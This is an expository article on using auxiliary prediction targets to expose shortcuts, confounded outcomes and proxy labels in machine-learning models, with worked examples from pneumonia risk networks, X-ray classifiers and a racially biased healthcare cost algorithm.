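# Extra prediction targets as a test of what a single training objective hides

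## What one training target leaves undetermined

In machine learning, an auxiliary target is any variable besides the main target that a model learns to predict or is tested for. A hospital's model might estimate each patient's chance of dying and, from the same records, the length of the stay and the result of a blood test. Engineers mostly add such targets because they tend to improve the main prediction, but they can also use them as a check. A model trained to predict one number may do well for reasons its makers would reject, and a second prediction sometimes reveals those reasons. Researchers have tried this check in medical prediction, in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward) and in reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers and so provide the scores used to train it.

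### From one objective to several

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers to minimize or maximize a quantity computed from its outputs. This quantity is the training objective, called the loss when lower is better. A model that predicts death has a low loss if it gives high probabilities of death to the patients who died and low ones to those who lived. The loss depends on nothing else about the model, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one has learned signs of a failing heart and the other the code of the ward that takes the sickest patients.

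A neural network works in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The numbers in the middle, the network's internal features, make up its representation of the input. A head is a small output layer that turns this representation into one prediction. When several heads read from the same features, those features form a shared representation. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes this as the most characteristic design for networks with several tasks: one common encoder, then a branch for each task. Training lowers a joint loss:

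L = L_main + Σₖ wₖ Lₖ

L_main is the error on the main target, Lₖ is the error on the k-th auxiliary target, and the weight wₖ sets how much that auxiliary error counts. When every weight is zero, only the main target shapes the shared features. As a weight grows, training pushes the features to encode the information needed to predict that auxiliary target, which the main head can also use.

Researchers usually add extra prediction targets to improve the main score, and the targets can do that without revealing anything about why the model makes its predictions. Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025), in *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to sort small photographs into 20 broad classes. The network alone got 71.9% right. Adding a second head that learned finer, human-made categories raised this to 75.5%. When the second head instead learned labels invented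 by another program, which was rewarded mainly for improving the main score, the network got 76.2% right. The invented labels helped at least as much as the human ones, although nobody had given them a meaning.

Theory points the same way. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, studied a network with two outputs that read the same hidden units and learn from noisy labels. In the linear version, with the main loss weighted 1 and the auxiliary loss weighted β, the error on the main target settles at

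ε = ε₀ [1 − ρ² β(1 − β)/(1 + β)]

where ε₀ is the error without the auxiliary output and ρ is the correlation between the weights that the two outputs place on the hidden units. If ρ is 0, the extra target changes nothing. If ρ is 1, the best weight is √2 − 1, about 0.41, and the error falls by about 17%. At β = 1 the gain is gone, and above that the extra target does damage. In this set-up the auxiliary loss leaves the best possible solution exactly where it was. The improvement comes from a better balance between noise and speed of learning, so there is no bad reason for the extra target to drive out. Anyone who wants to use extra targets as a test of reasons needs other evidence than a rise in the main score.

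One source of such evidence is the probe, a simple predictor fitted after the model's training is over. The researcher freezes the model, runs many inputs through it, records its internal features, and trains the probe to predict some property from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, and a probe trained to predict each word's part of speech from that model's features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about the property.

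A hospital can also compare the model's finished scores with a recorded variable, without examining or changing the model's internals. It can check whether patients with the same predicted risk are equally ill, or whether the model still ranks patients correctly among those who had the same kind of scan. This requires only the scores and the records, so it is the easiest of the three uses of an extra target and often the only one available to an outsider. Training on the target is the most intrusive because it produces a different model, and what a hospital learns from the version with extra heads may not hold for the version without them.

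### Three faults behind a good score

A high score on one target can hide a shortcut, a confounded outcome or a wrong proxy label. Each of these problems requires different extra data, though people often call all three "bias".

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the main target in the training data but stops doing so where the model is meant to work. A model can learn one even when the labels are correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to predict reasonably well. In such a case, the useful extra variable to predict is the suspected cue.

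A confounded outcome is recorded accurately, but it is affected by a confounder. This is a variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome, or both a treatment and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, explains the best-known example, in which asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients because doctors gave asthmatics more intensive care. The deaths were counted correctly, but the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone received the same care, and no hospital's records contain that. Fresh test data will not expose the problem if they come from hospitals that also give asthmatics more intensive care. The missing information is what treatment each patient received, and why.

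A proxy label is a measured variable that stands in for the one people care about, as when the cost of care stands in for illness. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) note in *Ground(less) Truth* that people making decisions usually reason about things nobody can observe directly, such as disease status or future job performance, while predictive models target whatever labels existing datasets contain. In criminal justice, rearrest stands in for reoffending. Arrests depend on more than offences, so the gap between the two matters more than random noise would. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which leaving a factor out of a model trained on a proxy is guaranteed to improve its predictions of the true outcome. A model with more factors can therefore predict the true outcome less well, and its score on the proxy won't show this.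 The remedy is to measure the true outcome directly for at least some of the people.

Tal treats confounded outcomes and badly chosen labels as two forms of one mismatch, between the target decision makers define and the target recorded in the data. That is fair as philosophy of measurement, but keeping the two apart helps when choosing an extra target. Treatment records do little for a hospital that has been predicting cost, and a direct measure of illness does not undo the effect of unequal treatment on deaths. Unlike a shortcut, either problem could remain in a model that predicted its label perfectly in every hospital.

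### Two models with the same accuracy

A hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 500 of them ill, illustrates the shortcut. Staff used a portable scanner for 90% of the ill patients, perhaps because they were too weak to move, and for 10% of the healthy ones. They used a fixed scanner for everyone else. So 450 ill and 50 healthy patients had portable scans, and 50 ill and 450 healthy patients had fixed ones.

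Model A classifies patients by the lesion, and correctly identifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones with any scanner. Model B classifies a patient as ill if the scan is portable, regardless of whether there is a lesion. The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

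| | Model A (reads the lesion) | Model B (reads the scanner) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 1,000 patients | 90% | 90% |
| AUC, all 1,000 patients | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy within one scanner type | 90% | 90% |
| AUC within one scanner type | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy where scanners are assigned evenly | 90% | 50% |
| Output matches the scanner type | 82% | 100% |

On the hospital's own patients, models A and B have the same accuracy and the same AUC. Splitting the patients by scanner reveals a difference in AUC but not in accuracy. Model B labels every patient with a portable scan as ill, which is 90% accurate because 450 of those 500 patients are ill. Its AUC on these scans is 0.5 because it gives every patient the same answer. At a second hospital, which assigns scanners evenly to ill and healthy patients, B does no better than chance, while A performs as well as before.

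The last row of the table shows how well each model's output predicts the scanner, which an auditor might check if they suspected a model of relying on it. B's output matches the scanner perfectly. A's matches in 82% of cases, far above the 50% expected from guessing, although A doesn't use the scanner at all. Of the 500 patients with portable scans, A calls 410 ill (405 who are and 5 who are not), and of the 500 with fixed scans it calls 410 healthy. A's output matches the scanner so often because most patients with portable scans at this hospital are ill and most with fixed scans are healthy. Improving A would make it look more reliant on the scanner, since a perfect detector of the disease would match the scanner in 90% of cases.

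Even if training is unlikely to produce a model as crude as B, an objective that rewards good ranking or good probabilities favours using the scanner as well as the lesion. A model that gives the two cues equal weight reaches an AUC of about 0.97 in the first hospital, against 0.90 for either cue alone. In the second hospital its AUC falls to 0.80, below that of A, so the single target favours the wrong model rather than merely leaving the choice open.

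A variable is *encoded* if someone can recover it from the model's internal features, whether or not the main output depends on it. It is *used* if changing it inside the model, or breaking its link with the outcome, changes the main output or its accuracy. Predicting the scanner from the model's features tests only whether the scanner is encoded, while testing the model at the second hospital, where the link between scanner and illness is broken, tests whether the scanner is used.

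Real X-ray models show the same gap. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs. In one training set of 10,000 images, all but 50 showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it; in another, the four combinations of sex and diagnosis were equally common. On a balanced test set, the network trained on the skewed data did substantially worse on its worst-served group, as it would if it relied on sex. Yet a probe could read the patient's sex from both networks almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.924 for the skewed one and 0.909 for the balanced one. The difference was larger in a second network design, 0.877 against 0.758, so skewed training can affect what a probe finds. But the probe still did well above chance on the balanced network, and an auditor with only one network to examine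 would have had nothing to compare it with.

### How the problem got its names

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from two papers published in 2020. In one, Geirhos and colleagues grouped failures from vision, language and other areas as shortcut learning, and illustrated them with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fitted these pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on new pictures drawn in the same way could not show which rule the network had learned. It had learned position and ignored shape, so its performance fell to chance when the objects were moved.

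D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In one of their experiments, ten models that read retinal photographs differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. The models scored alike on the usual test but differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. This result shows that the models behave differently, but identifying the features responsible requires a further measurement.

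Underspecification is still a problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an estimate that in 86% of medical-image classification papers, the chance that a claimed improvement is false exceeds 5%. That estimate omits variation between random seeds, and the paper's simulations show that including it raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study in prostate cancer, supports the call for stress tests that examine more than test performance, and examines the consequences when a risk model breaks rules that clinicians expect it to follow.

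### Four premises

Extra targets are meant to supply the missing measurement. A researcher predicts another variable from a model, or compares the model's scores with that variable. The researcher then concludes that the model does well on its main target by relying on something its makers would reject, but this conclusion requires four premises.

Two models can get the same score while relying on different variables. The scanner example proves this is possible but doesn't show how often it happens, and two real models with the same score may well rely on the same variables.

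The variable that matters here is the scanner, and an auditor could split the patients by it only because somebody had recorded which scanner each patient had. People have little reason to record a cue they don't suspect.

The extra prediction shows what the model uses, not only what it contains. Belinkov questions whether probes can show this, because a probe is trained separately from the model. A probe can therefore detect a property without showing whether the model uses it in its own predictions.

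Acting on a prediction changes the outcomes against which people later judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy near the end of life, so it reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival. The model predicts survival from tumour growth rate and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours the worse outlook. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre therefore withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped, they die sooner, and the model's AUC rises. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some of the harmful cases. Conversely, if a hospital that used to treat nobody starts giving an effective treatment to the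 patients at highest risk, the model's AUC can fall because some of the deaths it predicted no longer happen.

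## Pneumonia networks with extra outputs, and the asthma pattern they did not expose

In the mid-1990s, a project in Pittsburgh trained neural networks to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. The most accurate networks had extra outputs. The researchers still did not use these networks on patients, because a cruder program had revealed, without help from the extra outputs, a fault that the networks almost certainly shared.

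### Laboratory results as outputs

Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell (1995), in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present*, used the records of 14,199 pneumonia inpatients from 78 American hospitals, 10.9% of whom died. Most records held 30 basic measurements that doctors usually have before admission, such as age, sex and pulse, and 35 laboratory results that arrived only after admission.

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient doesn't yet have the laboratory results, so a model used for that decision can't take them as inputs. But researchers train the model after the patients' stays are over, when the results are on file. They therefore used a joint loss to train the network to predict both the risk of death and the later results from the 30 early measurements. After training, the network needed only those early measurements, and the extra predictions could be ignored. The paper compares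 this to a self-driving car, which can measure road markings accurately only as it passes them. Those measurements come too late to help with steering, but they can still be used as training data.

The researchers also tried predicting the missing laboratory results first and feeding those predictions in as inputs, but this helped less than using the results as extra outputs. Caruana and de Sa showed in 1996 that some features help more as outputs even when they are available as inputs.

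To judge the networks, the researchers ranked patients by predicted risk and counted the deaths among those ranked safest, since a hospital might send these patients home. They trained each network on only 1,000 patients, used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Share of patients judged safest | Deaths among them, ordinary network | Deaths among them, rankprop and extra outputs | Significant gain from the extra outputs alone? |
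|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40% | 0.74% | No |
| 20% | 1.90% | 1.27% | No |
| 30% | 2.52% | 1.97% | Yes |
| 40% | 3.40% | 2.69% | Yes |
| 50% | 4.21% | 3.64% | Yes |

In the first row, the error fell by 47%, from about 17 deaths to 9 among some 1,200 test patients. Much of this improvement came from a second technique, rankprop, which trains a network to predict each patient's place in a ranking by risk instead of a 0 for survival or a 1 for death. Because the records show only who died, in every training round the program ranks all who died above all who lived and orders the patients within each group by the network's current predictions. Compared with rankprop alone, the extra outputs lowered the error at every level, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant among the safest 10% and 20% of patients, whom a cautious hospital would send home first.

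The laboratory outputs were added to improve the ranking. Caruana (1997) retells the pneumonia experiment in *Multitask Learning* and states that the work is concerned only with accuracy, not with the intelligibility of what a network learns. The paper also explains why adding an output reveals little about the main one. Each output can ignore hidden units that do not help it by keeping its connections to them small, so a network can predict a patient's potassium level well without using potassium to predict death. Laboratory results such as white-cell counts also do not record how doctors treated the patient.

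### Outputs for intensive care and cost

A second dataset did record treatment. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients from five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, including people treated at home. Its main target was a "dire outcome": death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, respiratory or cardiac arrest, or shock. Of the 79 dire outcomes in the test set, 57% did not involve death, so a network trained on deaths alone would have learned to classify such patients as successes.

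The network had more than two dozen extra outputs, including whether the patient was treated at home or in hospital, whether they received intensive care or heart monitoring, the length of the stay and its total cost. Cooper and colleagues use the length of stay to explain why the extra outputs helped. The records show whether a patient had a dire outcome, but not how likely it was, so a patient who narrowly escaped one looks the same as a patient who was never in danger. The patient who narrowly escaped probably stayed longer, so a network that learns to predict the length of stay may form a finer measure of risk, which the main output can also use.

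With all 1,601 training patients, the network with extra outputs and rankprop reached an AUC of 0.863, against 0.854 for an ordinary network, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was much larger with only 100 training patients, at 0.830 against 0.726, but with 200 it shrank to 0.848 against 0.828. A simple Bayes model, which treats each symptom as independent evidence, reached 0.831 with 100 patients and no extra outputs. The extra outputs may have helped a neural network when data was scarce, but other methods performed just as well with as little data.

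Cooper and colleagues then estimated what would happen if hospitals followed the network. At a cautious threshold, they would send home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent home 280, also with five dire outcomes (1.8%). The team calculated that avoiding such admissions across American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 patients had been in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done equally well at home.

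The team stated this assumption and gave reasons for it. The threshold selected only patients at very low risk, the network took many of their characteristics into account, and in a separate trial with 1,743 patients, giving doctors a mortality model's predictions had reduced hospital resource use without harming patients. These are good reasons to expect the assumption to hold for most patients, but they are weaker for any group whose risk was low because of the care they received in hospital.

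### The asthma rule

The same project also tested programs that learn readable rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) applied one to the 14,199 inpatients. A typical rule classed patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. Asthma was among the 47 findings the program could use. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model trained on these records rests on the assumption that low-risk inpatients would be no more likely to die if treated at home.

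The asthma pattern that Tal analyses came from a rule learner trained on one of the project's datasets. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that lowered their death rate.

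Doctors at a project meeting offered an explanation for the asthma pattern. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that they said intensive care might be part of the explanation. They also thought that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Extra outputs may miss this second factor, because a hospital records who entered intensive care but may have no record of how long patients waited before coming in.

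The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern because a less accurate program had found it, but nobody had observed it in the networks directly. That is a sound guess, since the pattern helps to predict deaths, and a logistic regression (a model that gives each input a single weight) had also learned it. In the regression, the researchers could change the weight for asthma. They also had ideas for repairing the networks, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. So they ruled out the networks for their planned clinical trial and went ahead only with models that people could read.

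This choice seemed to reduce accuracy considerably. Caruana and colleagues give AUCs of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, which match the figures Cooper and colleagues published for 1,601 training patients. But in the same table, logistic regression reached 0.829 with half as many patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that its method of selecting variables caused the drop. On the larger dataset, the two models' AUCs differed by only about 0.02.

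By 2015 a readable model could close the gap. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model with interactions, which computes the log-odds of death as

β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one variable raises or lowers the risk, and each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of variables. Doctors can inspect every curve and redraw any that look dangerous. On the 14,199 patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It found the asthma pattern again, and it also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns the original project had missed. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, measured these effects in the same data. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds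 of death were 20% lower with asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on the decision it is used for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care should use it, because patients with asthma will survive more often as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. But it would mislead a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient at home or in hospital.

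### What two outputs would have shown

The 2005 network had an output for intensive care, so a researcher could have compared asthma's effect on this output with its effect on the main one. None of the pneumonia studies reports such a comparison. The following example is therefore hypothetical, with invented numbers, and for simplicity its main target is death.

Suppose that patients differ only in whether they have asthma. Without intensive care, 20% of the patients with asthma would die, and 12% of the others. Intensive care cuts anyone's risk to a quarter, and doctors give it to 90% of the patients with asthma but only 10% of the others. The share of patients who die is then

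- with asthma: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%
- without asthma: 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.1%

An accurate network reproduces these figures. Changing the asthma entry in a record from no to yes lowers the predicted risk of death by 4.6 percentage points and raises the predicted chance of intensive care by 80 points. It would be odd for a condition to make patients safer and also send nearly all of them to intensive care, so seeing both predictions should prompt a researcher to ask whether the care explains the lower risk of death.

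The comparison can't answer that question. It could give the same result in a second imaginary hospital, where patients with asthma really are less ill, doctors send them to intensive care out of habit, and intensive care makes no difference to anyone.

| | Intensive care saves lives | Patients with asthma are less ill |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted intensive care, with asthma | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted intensive care, without asthma | 10% | 10% |
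| Predicted deaths, with asthma | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Predicted deaths, without asthma | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Deaths with asthma if nobody gets intensive care | 20% | 6.5% |

Both outputs are identical in the two hospitals, even though withholding intensive care from patients with asthma would triple their deaths in the first and change nothing in the second. The few patients with asthma who did not receive intensive care could help tell the hospitals apart, since 20% of them die in the first and 6.5% in the second. In real records, though, these would probably be the mildest cases, so their survival would make withholding intensive care look safer than it is.

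The comparison can also miss a danger. If intensive care cut the risk of death by only a third, 14% of the patients with asthma would die, compared with 11.6% of the others. Asthma would then raise both outputs, as a serious illness normally does, so nothing would look unusual. But the network would estimate that asthma adds 2.4 percentage points to the risk of death, when without intensive care it adds 8.

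Training the network to predict intensive care would not have corrected its predictions of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, so learning this pattern reduces the loss on the main target, and better shared features only make it easier to learn. Intensive care could not simply become an input either, because it has not yet happened when a doctor decides whether to admit someone. Even where a treatment is already known, *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding confounding features as inputs may not be enough, since some of them are steps between a patient's condition and the outcome.

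Checking the predictions against actual deaths would make matters worse. A model that correctly gave patients with asthma a 20% risk of death without intensive care would seem far too pessimistic in the first hospital, where 6.5% of them die. An auditor who adjusted the model to match the deaths would introduce the asthma error. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes this problem for any subgroup that regularly receives effective treatment.

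### Clinical models that compare their outputs

Some recent clinical models with several outputs are still built mainly to predict well. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (2025), for example, tests whether learning both targets together improves performance. By contrast, *Benefit–Hematotoxicity Stratification in Patients with Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Receiving Platinum-Based Neoadjuvant Therapy* (2026) compares what its model's two outputs depend on. Predictions of a complete response depended mostly on tumour features, while predictions of severe damage to the blood depended more on the planned treatment and laboratory values. The researchers used the two predictions to group patients by likely benefit and harm, not to find a risk that treatment had hidden.

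*Causal Machine Learning for Surgical Interventions* (2025) describes a network with a separate output for each treatment. It predicts a patient's risk of complications after an operation from the front of the body and after one from the back, and the difference estimates how the choice of operation affects that patient's risk. A pneumonia network of this kind would predict the risk of death with and without intensive care, which is 5% and 20% for patients with asthma in the first imaginary hospital. Without the layers shared between the outputs, the surgical model's AUC for operations from the front fell from 0.849 to 0.721, and the estimated error in its treatment effects rose from 0.278 to 0.359. That error is only an estimate, because no patient has the operation both ways. If surgeons chose the approach for reasons missing from the records, the difference between the outputs would be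 misleading too.

*TWICE* (2026), a model of intensive-care records, allows a more direct test. Its developers added a treatment order to a patient's record and measured how the probabilities of later events changed. They set the expected direction of each effect in advance and included a drug, pantoprazole, that they expected to have no effect. They also used the model to emulate two clinical trials and compared its estimates for deaths in hospital with published ones. These comparisons can reveal when a model has mistaken the effect of treatment for a sign that the patient was healthy, at least for treatments already studied.

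Lengerich and colleagues came closest to the comparison the pneumonia project could have made, although they used separate models instead of two outputs of one network. They plotted the risk of death and the likelihood of treatment against the same blood measurements, using records from intensive-care units at one hospital. The risk of death was highest at moderately high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and fell sharply at very high levels. Use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6 milligrams per decilitre. Dialysis probably protects the sickest patients, and some patients with moderate levels would probably benefit from it too. Lengerich and colleagues add that proving this would take studies that follow new patients.

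Such comparisons help only if someone thinks to make them. The 2005 network had 196 inputs and more than two dozen extra outputs, so there are roughly 5,000 input-output pairs to examine. A computer can make every comparison, but many results will look odd for harmless reasons, and a person still has to decide which ones matter. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) describes one way to narrow the search. Clinicians ranked groups of intensive-care patients by how ill they expected them to be, and the researchers looked for the largest disagreements with the actual death rates. Some of these disagreements led to problems in the data. The method needs no output for treatment, and it would probably have flagged asthma because doctors considered it a serious danger.

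Lengerich and colleagues automated part of the search with a program that looks for sudden jumps in the risk curves and for places where risk peaks and then falls. It found the creatinine pattern without anyone suspecting dialysis first. But the program works only on measurements with many possible values, and the pneumonia records list asthma only as present or absent, so there is no curve to search.

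## Extra outcomes that test whether the target was the right one

The pneumonia project's target mattered to doctors, but treatment had distorted the records of it. A model can also be trained on accurate records of the wrong target. In the 2010s, American health systems used a score that predicted how much each patient's care would cost to choose who got extra help. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, and researchers found the fault only when they compared it with a second outcome, how ill the patients were.

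### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that selects patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Health systems ration these programmes because they are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can rarely examine such a product, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' later medical records.

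The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

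The researchers took 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015 and asked whether patients with the same score had the same outcome on average. With R for the score and Y for the outcome, they tested whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

A score is equally well calibrated for both groups if, at every score, the average outcome Y is the same in each group. The algorithm roughly passed this test when Y was the following year's cost. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients; in the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm failed when Y was the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8.

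Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings agreed with the count of conditions. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps correspond to mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%.

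The two comparisons disagree because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the gap must have other causes, perhaps transport, time off work, discrimination or distrust of doctors. In one trial that the paper cites, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

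A simple comparison of average costs would have been misleading. Black patients had higher costs than White patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because they were much more ill, averaging 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20.

### Why calibration on cost could not reveal the problem

Suppose that a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. More generally, if the system spends s_white or s_Black on each condition, patients with a predicted cost of r have r/s_white or r/s_Black conditions. The ratio between the two groups is

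s_white / s_Black = 2,000 / 1,600 = 1.25

at every score. The model's error does not appear in this formula, so a more accurate model of cost would leave the gap exactly where it was. In this invented example Black patients are 25% more ill at equal scores, close to the 26.3% that Obermeyer and colleagues found at the 97th percentile.

Checking a good score against the wrong outcome can also make it look bad. A score that ranked patients by illness would give the same rank to a Black patient and a white patient who each had five conditions, even if the Black patient cost $8,000 and the white patient $10,000. An auditor who compared the score with costs would conclude that it overrated Black patients, just as an auditor who checked against deaths would have rejected a correct estimate of the danger of asthma.

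Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, because the algorithm still had the previous year's bills. A Black patient with five conditions and a white patient with four may have run up the same costs, in which case the bills do not show which patient is sicker.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, generalize from cases like this one, arguing that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and extend it to many more people, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. If a model does badly for Black patients because few of them were in the training data, its errors for them will be larger, and comparing errors by group will reveal the problem. But if the label is flawed, as cost was, every test that uses it is flawed too, including comparisons between groups. *Representational Veracity in Data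 Science Health Research* likewise argues that the care-management model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost would have counted as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

The argument also applies outside hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues mention credit scores that predict outcomes tied to income, policing tools that predict recorded crime and hiring tools that predict supervisors' ratings. In each case, the makers chose the proxy because they can measure it for everyone, while a direct measure of what they want is expensive or missing.

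### The same inputs with three different labels

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, in the same way and again without race. The first predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, since care-management programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration and raise spending on primary care. The third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers then measured what share of the hospital's costs and illness came from the 3% of the remaining patients whom each model ranked highest.

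| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper describes the three models as performing similarly on all the outcomes, which is true of avoidable costs but understates the difference in illness. The model trained on illness did almost as well on avoidable costs as the one trained on total cost, but the patients it chose had 41% more active conditions. A hospital with a direct measure of illness could have noticed this difference without dividing patients by race, but only if it had trained a second model to compare with the first. The racial make-up of the top group changed far more, from 14.1% Black to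 26.7%.

A simulation with the original score produced a much larger change. It replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual illness during the year, which isn't available to any model in advance. It also brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the cut-off must have been sicker than some above it. The 46.5% therefore measures how large the disparity was, and a hospital that changed its label should expect a result closer to those of the retrained models.

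Doctors, who had the final say for most patients, did little to correct the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference which chance could easily explain. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9%.

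The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace the cost label with an index of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Because only the label had changed, the drop is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity.

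### When the second outcome is mismeasured too

An auditor who had chosen outpatient visits as the second outcome might have reached the opposite conclusion, that white patients needed more help. Black patients at this hospital were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94. Visits depend on access to care, as costs do, so the two measures can agree even when both are wrong about need.

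The count of chronic conditions has a milder form of this weakness, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If doctors had diagnosed 90% of white patients' conditions and only 80% of Black patients', the true counts at the 97th percentile would be 4.2 and 6.0 instead of 3.8 and 4.8, and the study would have understated the disparity. Blood tests don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, so their agreement with the count is reassuring, though people who rarely see a doctor also have fewer blood tests. An auditor should ask which way the second measure is likely to err, because an error that shrinks the measured gap doesn't threaten a finding that a gap exists.

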